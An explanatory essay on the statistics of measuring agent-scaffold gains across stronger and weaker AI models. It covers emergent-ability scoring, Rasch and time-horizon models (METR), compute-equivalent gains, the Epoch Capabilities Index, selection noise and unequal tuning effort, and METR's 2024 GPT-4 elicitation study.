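Researchers had already argued about all-or-nothing scoring in a debate over whether larger models gain abilities suddenly. Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent" abilities as those absent in small models but present in large ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the scoring often created the apparent jump in ability. For example, a model that gets each digit of a sum right half the time gets a five-digit answer entirely right only about 3% of the time.

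"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used arithmetic problems to test whether sudden gains in GPT-3 family models depend on how answers are scored. When only exact answers counted, performance on longer sums appeared to jump at a certain model size. When the same answers were scored by the number of changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, both of which gave either full credit or none.

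Later work found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed models through training. On two multiple-choice exams, accuracy stayed around the 25% expected from guessing until the model's average error in predicting text fell below a threshold. The probability the models assigned to the correct answer, which can change gradually, showed the same threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained from different random starting points on addition problems. The models' results formed two clusters, even on a continuous measure based on the worst error in the answer.

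*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that continuous measures smooth out some jumps in performance but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported cases.

A score that stays at the floor under a new scaffold is ambiguous in the same way. The agent may have improved in ways the grading did not detect, or the tasks may be so far beyond the model that the scaffold made no difference. Finding out which happened requires a finer measurement. The Rasch model cannot settle the question, because it assumes that any increase in ability raises the chance of success on every task.

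### What the remedies cost

Partial credit is one such measurement. In the 20-step example, a score based on individual steps would rise by the full five points. AppWorld already checks each task with several tests, so a grader could count how many pass. But someone has to decide which parts deserve credit and how much. SWE-bench includes tests that already pass before the agent has changed anything, and counting them would give credit to an agent that did nothing. Partial credit can also overstate practical value. A login system that rejects an empty password but accepts a null one could earn partial credit, yet it is still open to intruders. Equal amounts of credit also don't necessarily represent equal amounts of ability. Ge and colleagues note that their pass-or-fail model would need an extension to handle partial credit.

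Comparing the two scaffolds task by task makes better use of existing results, but it requires the outcome of every task. The six extra successes at full precision on AppWorld could mean that the new scaffold solved six tasks the old one failed and failed none the old one solved. Chance would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. The published totals would be the same if the new scaffold had gained ten tasks and lost four, but an imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Breaking results down by difficulty leaves fewer tasks in each group. The easiest AppWorld level has about 57, too few to estimate a 10-point gain precisely.

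With enough task-by-task results, researchers can test for an interaction between model and scaffold. Ge and colleagues tried a version of their predictive model in which some language models respond more strongly than others to scaffold quality. They measured how often each version gave a successful run on SWE-bench Verified a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one. The versions with and without varying responses both scored 93.9%. This is weak evidence against an interaction, because a very different formula, which used only the higher of the model's ability and the scaffold's, scored almost as well, at 93.7%. Ge and colleagues also caution that model and scaffold may stop being independent as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

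A score is censored when the measurement stops at a limit but the underlying quantity goes beyond it, as when a partial-credit score stops at 100%. Tobit regression, a standard statistical method for such data, estimates how far the underlying quantity extends past the limit, on the assumption that it is normally distributed. The estimate can be badly wrong if it isn't.

An ordinary binomial model of passes and failures allows for a small positive success rate behind a score of zero, but it can't determine how small that rate is. Suppose a model goes from 0 of 50 to 5 of 50 with a new scaffold, and its true rate with that scaffold is 10%. If its true baseline was 5.8%, it gained about 0.6 in log-odds, and if the baseline was 0.1%, it gained 4.7. Narrowing that range requires assumptions about plausible baselines or more attempts. Two scores of 100% are even less informative, because they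 are compatible with no gain or a very large one.

The most direct remedy is to give each model tasks matched to its ability. In the Rasch model, a task provides p(1 − p) units of information about ability, where p is the chance of success. A task with a 50% chance provides about 13 times as much information as one with a 2% chance, and about five times as much as one with a 95% chance. Ge and colleagues used this rule to choose tasks for 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, where a full run costs $350 to $500 on average. Their method first predicts an agent's ability by adding the known abilities of its model and scaffold. This prediction, made before the agent attempted any tasks, was about as accurate as an estimate from ten random tasks.

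That starting prediction assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, so it biases the estimated interaction towards zero when an agent has attempted only a few tasks. By about 40 tasks, the agent's own results outweighed the prediction. The models also attempt different tasks, so researchers have to compare abilities estimated from the Rasch model instead of success rates.

Choosing suitable tasks requires knowing how difficult they are, and this usually requires results from other agents that have already attempted them. Ge and colleagues can predict difficulty from a task's description, tests and reference solution, but they consider the predictions for a new benchmark a coarse first estimate. If no agent has ever solved a task, the results show only that it is very hard. Human completion time can give a better idea of its difficulty, because a study by Liu and colleagues, cited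 by Ge and colleagues, found that estimated difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time.

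## Time horizons and other scales without a fixed maximum

Human working time has no upper limit, so a scale based on it does not have to stop at 100%. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a Berkeley research non-profit that tests AI systems, built such a scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They define an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people need.

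### From passes and failures to a ratio of horizons

METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do most of the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. An agent then attempts each task six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. The last step is a logistic regression:

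ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The regression finds the h and β that best fit the results, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. The model resembles the Rasch model, except that a task's difficulty comes from human time instead of other agents' results.

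Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a slope (β) of about 0.86. An agent with that slope and a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. These percentages are averages over tasks that vary a lot. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always passed around a third of the tasks near that length and always failed another third.

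Suppose a new scaffold doubles the agent's one-hour horizon and leaves β unchanged. The agent's odds of success then rise by a factor of about 1.8 on every task. Its success rate rises from 80% to 88% on 12-minute tasks, from 50% to 64% on one-hour tasks and from 20% to 31% on five-hour tasks. The logarithm of the ratio of horizons equals the log-odds gain divided by β, so if two models have the same β, comparing their horizon ratios is the same as comparing their log-odds gains on tasks of a given length.

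An evaluator could also subtract one horizon from the other, so evaluators still have to choose between absolute and relative gains. METR (2026) reports figures from its move between two evaluation systems, its own Vivaria and the open-source Inspect. The two systems ran the models in different scaffolds. The table treats Inspect as the baseline and covers the 170 tasks in METR's original suite.

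| | Inspect (baseline) | Vivaria | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0 min | 9.2 min | +3.2 min | 1.53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 56 min | −3 min | 0.95 |
| o3 | 78 min | 94 min | +16 min | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 164 min | 122 min | −42 min | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 270 min | 289 min | +19 min | 1.07 |

Opus 4.5's time horizon grew by almost six times as many minutes as GPT-4o's, but that was an increase of only 7%, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Most of these changes could be noise. When METR compared the scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. On the current suite of 228 tasks, o3's advantage disappeared, with a horizon of 119 minutes under Inspect and 116 under Vivaria.

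Neither column measures labour saved. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that doubling the horizon does not double the work people can hand over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

METR also fits a separate slope for each agent, and a scaffold can change the slope as well as the horizon. In a check of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. This happened because the regression could fit a much steeper curve without the failures on short tasks. A scaffold that only prevented careless mistakes on short tasks would therefore seem to harm Opus 4.6 when measured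 by the 50% horizon and help it greatly when measured by the 80% horizon. Among the models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop in the 50% horizon, probably because it was closest to the limit of the task suite.

Holding the slope fixed avoids this, because extra successes can then only raise the horizon. METR also found that using the same slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than using separate slopes.

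### Ten times longer but not much harder

The regression assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that they constrained never to slope downwards. In one version, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task from the results of all the systems that attempted it.

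The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task was typically not much harder for an AI system than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

As an invented example, suppose difficulty rises by 0.5 between 3 and 30 minutes and by 2 between 30 minutes and 5 hours, and rises evenly with the logarithm of time within each interval. A scaffold that adds 0.5 to every model's ability raises a weak model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, a factor of 10, but raises a strong model's from 30 minutes to 53, a factor of 1.8. If the scaffold had instead doubled both horizons, the strong model would have gained four times as much ability as the weak one.

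The evidence for the flat region is fairly good. Both of Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a single-slope logistic regression did, with better average scores on all 12 measures. The improvement came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly of GPT-4's generation. The old and new curves nearly coincided for the strongest systems, so the correction matters most when the weak model in a comparison has a horizon in the 2-to-15-minute range.

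Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons, which assume a straight line, tracked their own estimates of ability almost perfectly (R² = 0.996 after rescaling). Their corrected horizons matched those estimates less closely. The straight-line regression uses every task, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on its estimate of overall ability, even if the regression converts that ability into the wrong number of minutes.

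An evaluator comparing a doubling of a weak model's horizon with a doubling of a strong model's should therefore check which kind of horizon was used. Equal ratios of straight-line horizons probably represent roughly equal gains in ability. Corrected horizons give more accurate minutes, but the evaluator has to convert them back into ability before comparing gains. The close match comes from comparing different AI systems across the whole suite, so it may not hold for a scaffold that helps only with tasks of a certain length.

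### When the suite runs out of long tasks

A time horizon has no fixed maximum, but the tasks used to measure it only go up to a certain length. In METR's suite, no task is longer than 30 hours. The suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

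When a model's time horizon is longer than the longest tasks in the benchmark, estimating it requires extending the fitted curve. Suppose a strong model completes 70% of 20-hour tasks and a new scaffold raises this to 80%. If the curve's slope is 0.86, the model's horizon rises from about 54 hours to 100, a factor of 1.9. If the slope is 0.6, the horizon rises from about 82 hours to 202, a factor of 2.5. The slope comes from shorter tasks, so the measured gain on very long tasks depends partly on how the model performs on easy ones.

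Small groups of tasks can also change a model's horizon substantially near the limit. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks whose text is public, mainly because the model did so well on a few research-engineering tasks rated at eight hours. METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. A scaffold suited to that kind of work could raise a strong model's horizon by hours, while a weak model that fails those tasks with either scaffold would gain nothing from it.

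The bottom of the scale has a similar problem. METR added very short tasks to test early models, and says in its note on limitations that whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to the long-run trend. That is reasonable for a trend that covers several orders of magnitude. But when a scaffold's gain is measured as the ratio of two horizons, an error of that size in one of them would change the gain by a factor of six.

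The error margins on time horizons are wide even in the middle of the range, historically about a factor of two in each direction. Much of that uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, and it affects all agents in similar ways. The ratio of two horizons measured on the same tasks is therefore usually more certain than either horizon alone. The uncertainty in the ratio can be estimated by resampling the tasks, but not from the published intervals for the separate horizons.

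### Gains measured in training compute

A scaffold gain can also be expressed as the increase in training compute that would raise a model's score by the same amount. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. They take the scores, with and without the scaffold, of a model trained with compute C. They then estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the higher score without the scaffold. The gain is C′/C.

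Davidson and colleagues' estimates cover models up to GPT-4's generation and are based on other researchers' published results. One estimate is for LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions and reflects on failed attempts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with simple prompting. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train, so they estimated that LATS improved performance by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would. LATS also used roughly 80 times as much compute to produce each answer.

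For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain equivalent to about 400 times as much compute. LATS scored 71, 39 points more than ReAct's 32. With plain prompting, GPT-4 had led GPT-3.5 by 15 points. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, 39 points correspond to a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4 had led by 20 points, the same calculation would have given about 90. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain because it rests on two data points. The method also assumes that a percentage point is worth the same amount of compute anywhere on the scale, so floors and ceilings can distort its results.

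A single multiplier is unlikely to hold for models of every size. Davidson and colleagues note that prompting a model to reason step by step usually helped larger models more, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. They calculated each gain only at the model size the original researchers had tested, and avoided applying it to larger models.

When the gain varies with model size, its definition becomes ambiguous. Suppose models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute score 20%, 40% and 60% without a scaffold. With the scaffold, the smallest model still scores 20%, but the middle one scores 60%. The middle model now matches one trained with ten times the compute, so its gain is 10. Davidson and colleagues point out that it would be equally valid to measure how much compute the scaffold saves at a fixed score. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, a model needs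 10 units to reach 40% without the scaffold and about 3.2 with it, so the gain is about 3.2.

The measure doesn't work when a model cannot do the task at all without a scaffold, or when more training would not raise the model's score. Many agent tasks are impossible without tools, so Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead. The strongest available model also has no larger model to compare it with, so an analyst has to extrapolate. Comparing weak and strong models would then mean comparing a measured gain for the weak model with a forecast for the strong one.

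### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

ln(score/(1 − score)) = α × (C − D)

Scores from models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they share no benchmark. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

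Because those two values are arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful, not relative gains. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50, the gap would still be 20 points, but GPT-5's score would be 67% higher than the other model's instead of 15% higher. In theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150, because both add the same amount to the log-odds of the score on any given benchmark.

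The method applies the logistic assumption to a benchmark's overall score, but that assumption can fail when a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard tasks. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but find it useful. For example, Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images. A scaffold built for programming could likewise raise a model's coding scores without changing its other scores, and its effect on the index would depend on how many coding benchmarks the model was tested on.

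Floors and ceilings also remain a problem on these scales. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks because few models have done well on them.

To measure a scaffold gain this way, a researcher would have to enter each combination of model and scaffold separately, with scores on at least four benchmarks, the minimum for a rating. The existing ratings cannot be used for this because many of the scores come from outside sources that gave different models different scaffolds. A model's rating therefore already includes some benefit from whichever scaffolds its testers used.

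### Which assumption to accept

The main advantage of time horizons and the Epoch index is that they cover a wide range of tasks or benchmarks, so weak and strong models both face some tasks of suitable difficulty. The compute-equivalent gain instead expresses improvements on unrelated benchmarks in a common unit. However, a ratio of horizons is a fair comparison only if each doubling of human time adds equal difficulty, and a ratio of compute only if multiplying compute by the same factor always adds equal ability. Comparing differences on the Epoch index assumes that a single capability affects every benchmark through a logistic curve. Time horizons are the easiest of the three to check, provided that both models' horizons are well inside the range of the tasks, because researchers can test the assumption about human time with task-by-task results, as Nguyen and Fithian did.

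## Unequal tuning effort between models

An agent's score depends partly on how much work people have put into its scaffold, and they may have done more of this work for one model than for another. Changing the score scale cannot correct for that difference.

Engineers read transcripts of failed runs and rewrite the prompts. They try different combinations of prompts, tools and settings. They can also let the agent use more tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and so take more turns. Sometimes they only have to fix a fault. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that often committed their changes to a code repository too early, so the grader received an empty submission. Adding a check before submission could raise an agent's pass rate by over 2%.

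An effort curve shows how a model's score rises with tuning effort. The table gives an invented curve that is the same for a strong model and a weak one. The weak model is tested on easier tasks, so both start at 40% with the baseline scaffold.

| Configurations of the new scaffold tried on the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 40 | 56% |

A team develops the new scaffold on the strong model, tries 40 configurations and reaches 56%, a gain of 16 points. It then runs the weak model with the winning configuration and reaches 48%, a gain of 8 points. The repaired tools help both models, but the prompts correct mistakes that only the strong model makes. With the same amount of work, the weak model would also have gained 16 points. If the team had developed the scaffold on the weak model instead, that model could have appeared to gain twice as much as the strong one.

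Tuning the baseline scaffold instead shrinks the measured gain. If the team had also improved the strong model's baseline scaffold, raising its baseline score from 40% to 50%, the strong model's gain would have shrunk to 6 points, less than the weak model's 8. Readers therefore need to know how much effort went into each of the four scores.

### How much of a best score is luck

Trying more configurations raises the best score because the team may find a better configuration and because it has more chances of a lucky result (selection noise).

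A team might try ten equally good configurations on one model, each with a 50% chance of solving any of 100 tasks. The score of a single configuration has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate. If the team picks the top scorer and reports that same score, it will overstate the success rate by about 7.7 points on average. If it tries only one configuration on the other model, it will on average find an interaction of 7.7 points where none exists.

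Trying ten configurations on both models doesn't fully solve the problem if the models' success rates differ. For a model with a 5% chance of solving each task, the best of ten scores is only about 3.6 points too high on average, so an equal search would still favour the model near 50% by about 4 points.

Selection noise is smaller on larger benchmarks, but it can still matter. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three models and two scaffolds. Scores from one run per task had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points, even at temperature 0, which should make a model's output most predictable. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten equally good configurations would score about 2.3 points too high. The paper warns that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

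Testing the winner on fresh tasks removes selection noise and leaves any real improvement. If all ten configurations are equally good, the winner's expected score falls back to 50%. If their true success rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the ten scores is about 10.9 points above the average configuration, and about half of that lead, 5.4 points, remains on fresh tasks.

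Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 revise the scaffold for a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, using about 20 development tasks from each field, and tested the result on the remaining tasks. On unseen problems with NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, GPT-5-mini scored 77% with the new scaffold and 62% with a hand-designed one that prompted it to reason step by step. On bug reports from the Django web framework, it solved 127 of 211 with the new scaffold and 123 with the hand-designed one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

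### What happened when researchers equalised the tuning

Unequal tuning was a problem in machine learning long before agents. Researchers usually tune their own new method carefully and compare it with older results that involved less tuning.

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used the same automatic tuner on three language model designs: the LSTM, which dates from 1997, the newer recurrent highway network, and NAS, which came from an automated search. The table shows results on a standard collection of English text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Melis and colleagues considered a difference of 1.0 statistically robust.

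| Design | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The models in the table have between 24 and 28 million parameters. The highway network led the LSTM by 3.6 points before the new tuning and trailed it by 3.9 afterwards. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they called "nearly unavoidable during model development". They tried three depths of LSTM and only one of each rival, but even the worst LSTM, at 59.6, clearly beat the highway network.

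They also checked for selection noise by retraining the best configurations from new random starting points. The tuner's original validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one of the models. If those configurations had all been equally good, the luckiest would have scored more than three standard deviations better than average, so most of the improvement was probably real.

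*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach et al., 2017) compared seven variants of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by competing with a second network that classifies images as real or fake. It tested 100 random configurations of each variant. Most variants could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and none consistently beat the version from the original 2014 paper. A supposedly bad variant with a large tuning budget could outperform a good one with a small budget. When every variant had a small budget, the scores varied too much for any statistically significant comparison.

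In metric learning, a network learns to place similar images close together. Many papers in the field claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that these papers relied on very low scores for the old method. Some of these scores, which later papers kept citing, seemed to come from a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the information in each batch of images. Most papers had also used the test data to choose their own settings, which adds selection noise.

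Musgrave and colleagues gave each method 50 rounds of automatic tuning and tested it on image classes not used in the tuning. On bird photos, the contrastive loss, an older method, matched a photo to another of the same species 68.1% of the time, slightly more often than any newer method. On car photos, it scored 81.8%, compared with 85.5% for the best method. The newer methods were at most slightly better overall.

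These experiments show that careful researchers can publish a clear ranking that disappears or reverses once every method gets equal tuning. But none of them involved agents, so they don't measure how large the effect is for scaffolds.

### The expected best score for a given budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting an effort curve instead of one best score. A researcher tries a number of random configurations and keeps all their scores. The curve then estimates the best score that someone could expect after trying n configurations:

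expected best of n = sum over all scores v of v × (F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ)

F(v) is the share of configurations that scored v or less, and G(v) is the share that scored less than v. The probability that the best of n random picks scored exactly v is F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ. For example, if five configurations scored 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, the expected best score is 50% for one pick, 54% for two and 57.9% for five.

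The method needs no extra runs, and it can show that a ranking depends on the budget. Dodge and colleagues compared a simple logistic regression with a neural network for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The regression had the higher expected score with up to ten configurations, and the network did with more than ten. In another experiment, they compared three ways of representing words. One was best with less than two hours of computing, another with about six hours to a day, and the third with ten days.

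The formula tends to give values slightly too low because it allows the same configuration to come up twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the formula is biased and derived an unbiased alternative. In the example with five scores, averaging the better score over all ten pairs of different configurations gives 55% for two tries instead of 54%.

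Evaluators of agents could draw one curve for each model and compare gains at the same number of configurations. The curve uses the scores that guided the search, so it includes selection noise unless the evaluator scores each winner again on separate tasks. It also assumes that the configurations are random, whereas engineers use what they learn from each failure to choose the next one. An automatic search over random combinations of prompts and tools would fit this assumption, but it would probably miss improvements that an engineer would find by reading transcripts.

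### A scaffold built for a small model

If engineers design most scaffolds for strong models, weak models may do badly in them for reasons that have little to do with ability. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, the developer itayinbarr tested this idea with little-coder, a scaffold for small models that run on a personal computer. The model was a compressed version of Qwen3.5-9B, which has about nine billion parameters. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, it scored 19.11% in the widely used Aider scaffold and averaged 45.56% over two runs in little-coder.

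The scaffold prevents mistakes that small models often make. Its file-writing tool blocks attempts to overwrite an existing file and prompts the model to edit the file instead. This block occurred at least once on about 57% of exercises. If the model produces more than 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the scaffold stops it and prompts it to answer without further reasoning. The scaffold also repairs badly formatted tool requests and adds short notes on relevant algorithms.

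Chance cannot explain the difference between Aider and little-coder. Two identical runs of little-coder solved 101 and 104 exercises, with 22 solved only in the first run and 25 only in the second. When little-coder is compared with Aider, 69 exercises were solved only by little-coder and 11 only by Aider. Picking the highest-scoring of many versions cannot explain the difference either. Given how much the two little-coder runs differed, the luckiest of 100 equally good versions would score only about 5 points above its true level.

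But this is one developer's test of their own scaffold, on one model and one benchmark. itayinbarr does not mention using separate exercises to develop the scaffold, so some of its features, such as the algorithm notes, may suit these exercises better than other programming work. The developer also did not remove the features one at a time, so the test doesn't show which of them mattered. The agent had up to 20 turns per attempt, while Aider called the model once in each of its two attempts. The agent averaged 492 seconds on each failed exercise, compared with 224 for Aider.

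itayinbarr did help the baseline, Aider, by giving it the same room for text as little-coder and tripling its time limit for each response so that slow hardware would not cause failures. Without these changes, the gain might have looked larger.

The test provides only two of the four scores needed to measure an interaction between model strength and scaffold. little-coder's score was higher than the public scores of some much larger models, including GPT-4.5 Preview, but nobody had fitted a scaffold to those models for this comparison. A strong model might need few of little-coder's safeguards, but it could still gain from the extra turns or do worse because of the limit on reasoning.

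### Five scaffolds or five attempts

To show how much a scaffold matters, Hao and colleagues compared five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports. At least one scaffold solved 184 of the bugs, the best one solved 147, and all five solved only 52. The best scaffold missed 37 bugs that another solved, and Hao and colleagues attribute those misses to the scaffold. But a single scaffold would also solve more bugs in five attempts than in one.

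*Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) ran each of three agents ten times with identical settings and also compared ten different agents, a design that can separate the two effects. The count of 184 has no matching set of repeated runs, so we can only estimate what repetition would have produced.

If the best scaffold always solved 110 of the bugs and had a 50% chance on each of another 74, a single run would solve 147 on average, and five runs together would solve about 182. Repetition alone would then account for almost the whole gap. Any two of these runs would disagree on about 12% of the bugs. That rate is realistic, since it is close to the median of 13% in Liu and Han's repeated runs and well below the 21% between the two little-coder runs.

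The gain from repeated runs depends on the chance of success on each uncertain bug. If two runs still disagreed on 12% of the bugs, five runs would add only about 23 bugs to the first run's total with an 80% chance of success on each uncertain bug, and about 55 with a 20% chance. Repetition could therefore explain most or all of the 37 bugs, but only repeated runs of the best scaffold could confirm this.

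The small overlap is also weak evidence that the scaffolds have different strengths, because repeated runs of a single scaffold could overlap about as little. If a scaffold always solved 48 bugs and had a 50% chance of solving each of another 141, it would solve about 185 at least once in five runs and about 52 every time. But each run would solve only about 118, and would be extremely unlikely to match the best scaffold's 147. That total is therefore better evidence of a real difference than the overlap is.

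A user could not easily reach a score of 184 either, because someone would have to pick the correct repair for each bug. In one group that Zhang and colleagues studied, each agent solved 26.6% of bugs on average, and 54.3% of bugs were solved by at least one agent. When a language model reviewed the candidate repairs and chose one for each bug, the group scored 34.3%.

### Three meanings of a fair comparison

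A comparison can be fair in that both models use the same scaffold, both receive equal tuning effort, or each uses the best scaffold anyone has found for it. The table applies all three standards to the invented models from the start of this section, assuming developers have tried 40 configurations on the strong model and 10 on the weak one.

| What the evaluator holds equal | Strong model | Weak model | Difference in gains |
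|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold, with settings tuned on the strong model | 56% | 48% | 8 points |
| Effort, at ten configurations each | 52% | 52% | 0 points |
| Use of the best known scaffold for each model | 56% | 52% | 4 points |

Testing both models with the same scaffold suits a company that already has an agent and wants to know what would happen if it replaced only the model. The result applies only to that scaffold, so it doesn't show what either model could do after further work. Using scaffolds from several developers would reduce the chance that they all favour the same model.

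Equal effort is the right comparison for a team that has, say, a month to build an agent and hasn't chosen a model. The team still has to decide what to hold equal. If a run with the strong model costs five times as much, the money for eight configurations on that model pays for 40 on the weak one. The order of the work also matters, because engineers apply what they learn from the first model to the second. Equal budgets also favour methods with fewer settings to adjust. Lucic and colleagues accepted this advantage as fair, because users have to search for good settings too.

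Comparing models using the best known scaffold for each shows what skilled users can get from them today, which matters for assessing the risks of a model that is already public. But more people build scaffolds for popular models, and new models have had little time to attract them. A difference in gains may therefore reflect popularity or age, and it can change when someone publishes a better scaffold.

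All three comparisons are more complicated when a model's maker trained it inside the maker's own scaffold. Such a model may have made thousands of file edits in one format during training. In a common scaffold that uses another format, it may make errors that a model without this training would not, so using the same scaffold no longer treats the two models equally. Giving both models a month of engineering after release doesn't equalise the effort either, because the training was also tuning. A comparison using the best known scaffold for each model would normally include the maker's own, but that comparison would measure the model and scaffold as a pair.

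The effect of this kind of training could also be mistaken for an effect of strength. If makers train their strongest models most heavily inside their own scaffolds, those models will gain the most when an evaluator switches from a generic scaffold to the maker's, even if greater ability doesn't help a model use an unfamiliar scaffold. An evaluator could test for this by running a strong model and a weak one in each maker's scaffold and in a new one that neither model was trained with. If the strong model gains more than the weak one only in its own maker's scaffold, the difference is probably due to familiarity with that scaffold.

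## How METR measures and reports elicitation

In March 2024, METR measured how much post-training and better scaffolds had improved agents built on two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Post-training is the further training that teaches a raw language model to follow instructions and use tools. Both models are now obsolete, but the study is still relevant because METR ran a strong model and a weak one in the same scaffolds and admitted to tuning them unequally.

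### Two OpenAI models in four scaffolds

The researchers built four scaffolds of increasing complexity.

- The basic scaffold had a short prompt and could run Python code and command-line instructions.
- The chat scaffold used OpenAI's own message format and its built-in way of requesting tools.
- The "all tools" scaffold added file editing, web browsing, image input and tools for structured reasoning, along with revised prompts.
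- The most elaborate scaffold generated eight possible actions at each step and carried out the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a version of the same language model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The 195 tasks included repairing servers, building simple web services and answering questions from GAIA. The researchers had not used any of these tasks while developing the scaffolds. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, and success rates had stopped rising by that point.

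| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | All tools with reward model | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points before rounding. The researchers' scaffolding added another 8, which was not statistically significant. Post-training had the larger effect on all four scales. Its log-odds gain, for example, was about 2.1, compared with 0.36 for the scaffolding. But the researchers spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and better prompts might have raised the 5% baseline. They also lacked full access to GPT-4, which limited how far they could improve it.

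More complicated scaffolds did not always help. Two publicly available ones, AutoGPT and a ReAct agent built with the LangChain library, did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model.

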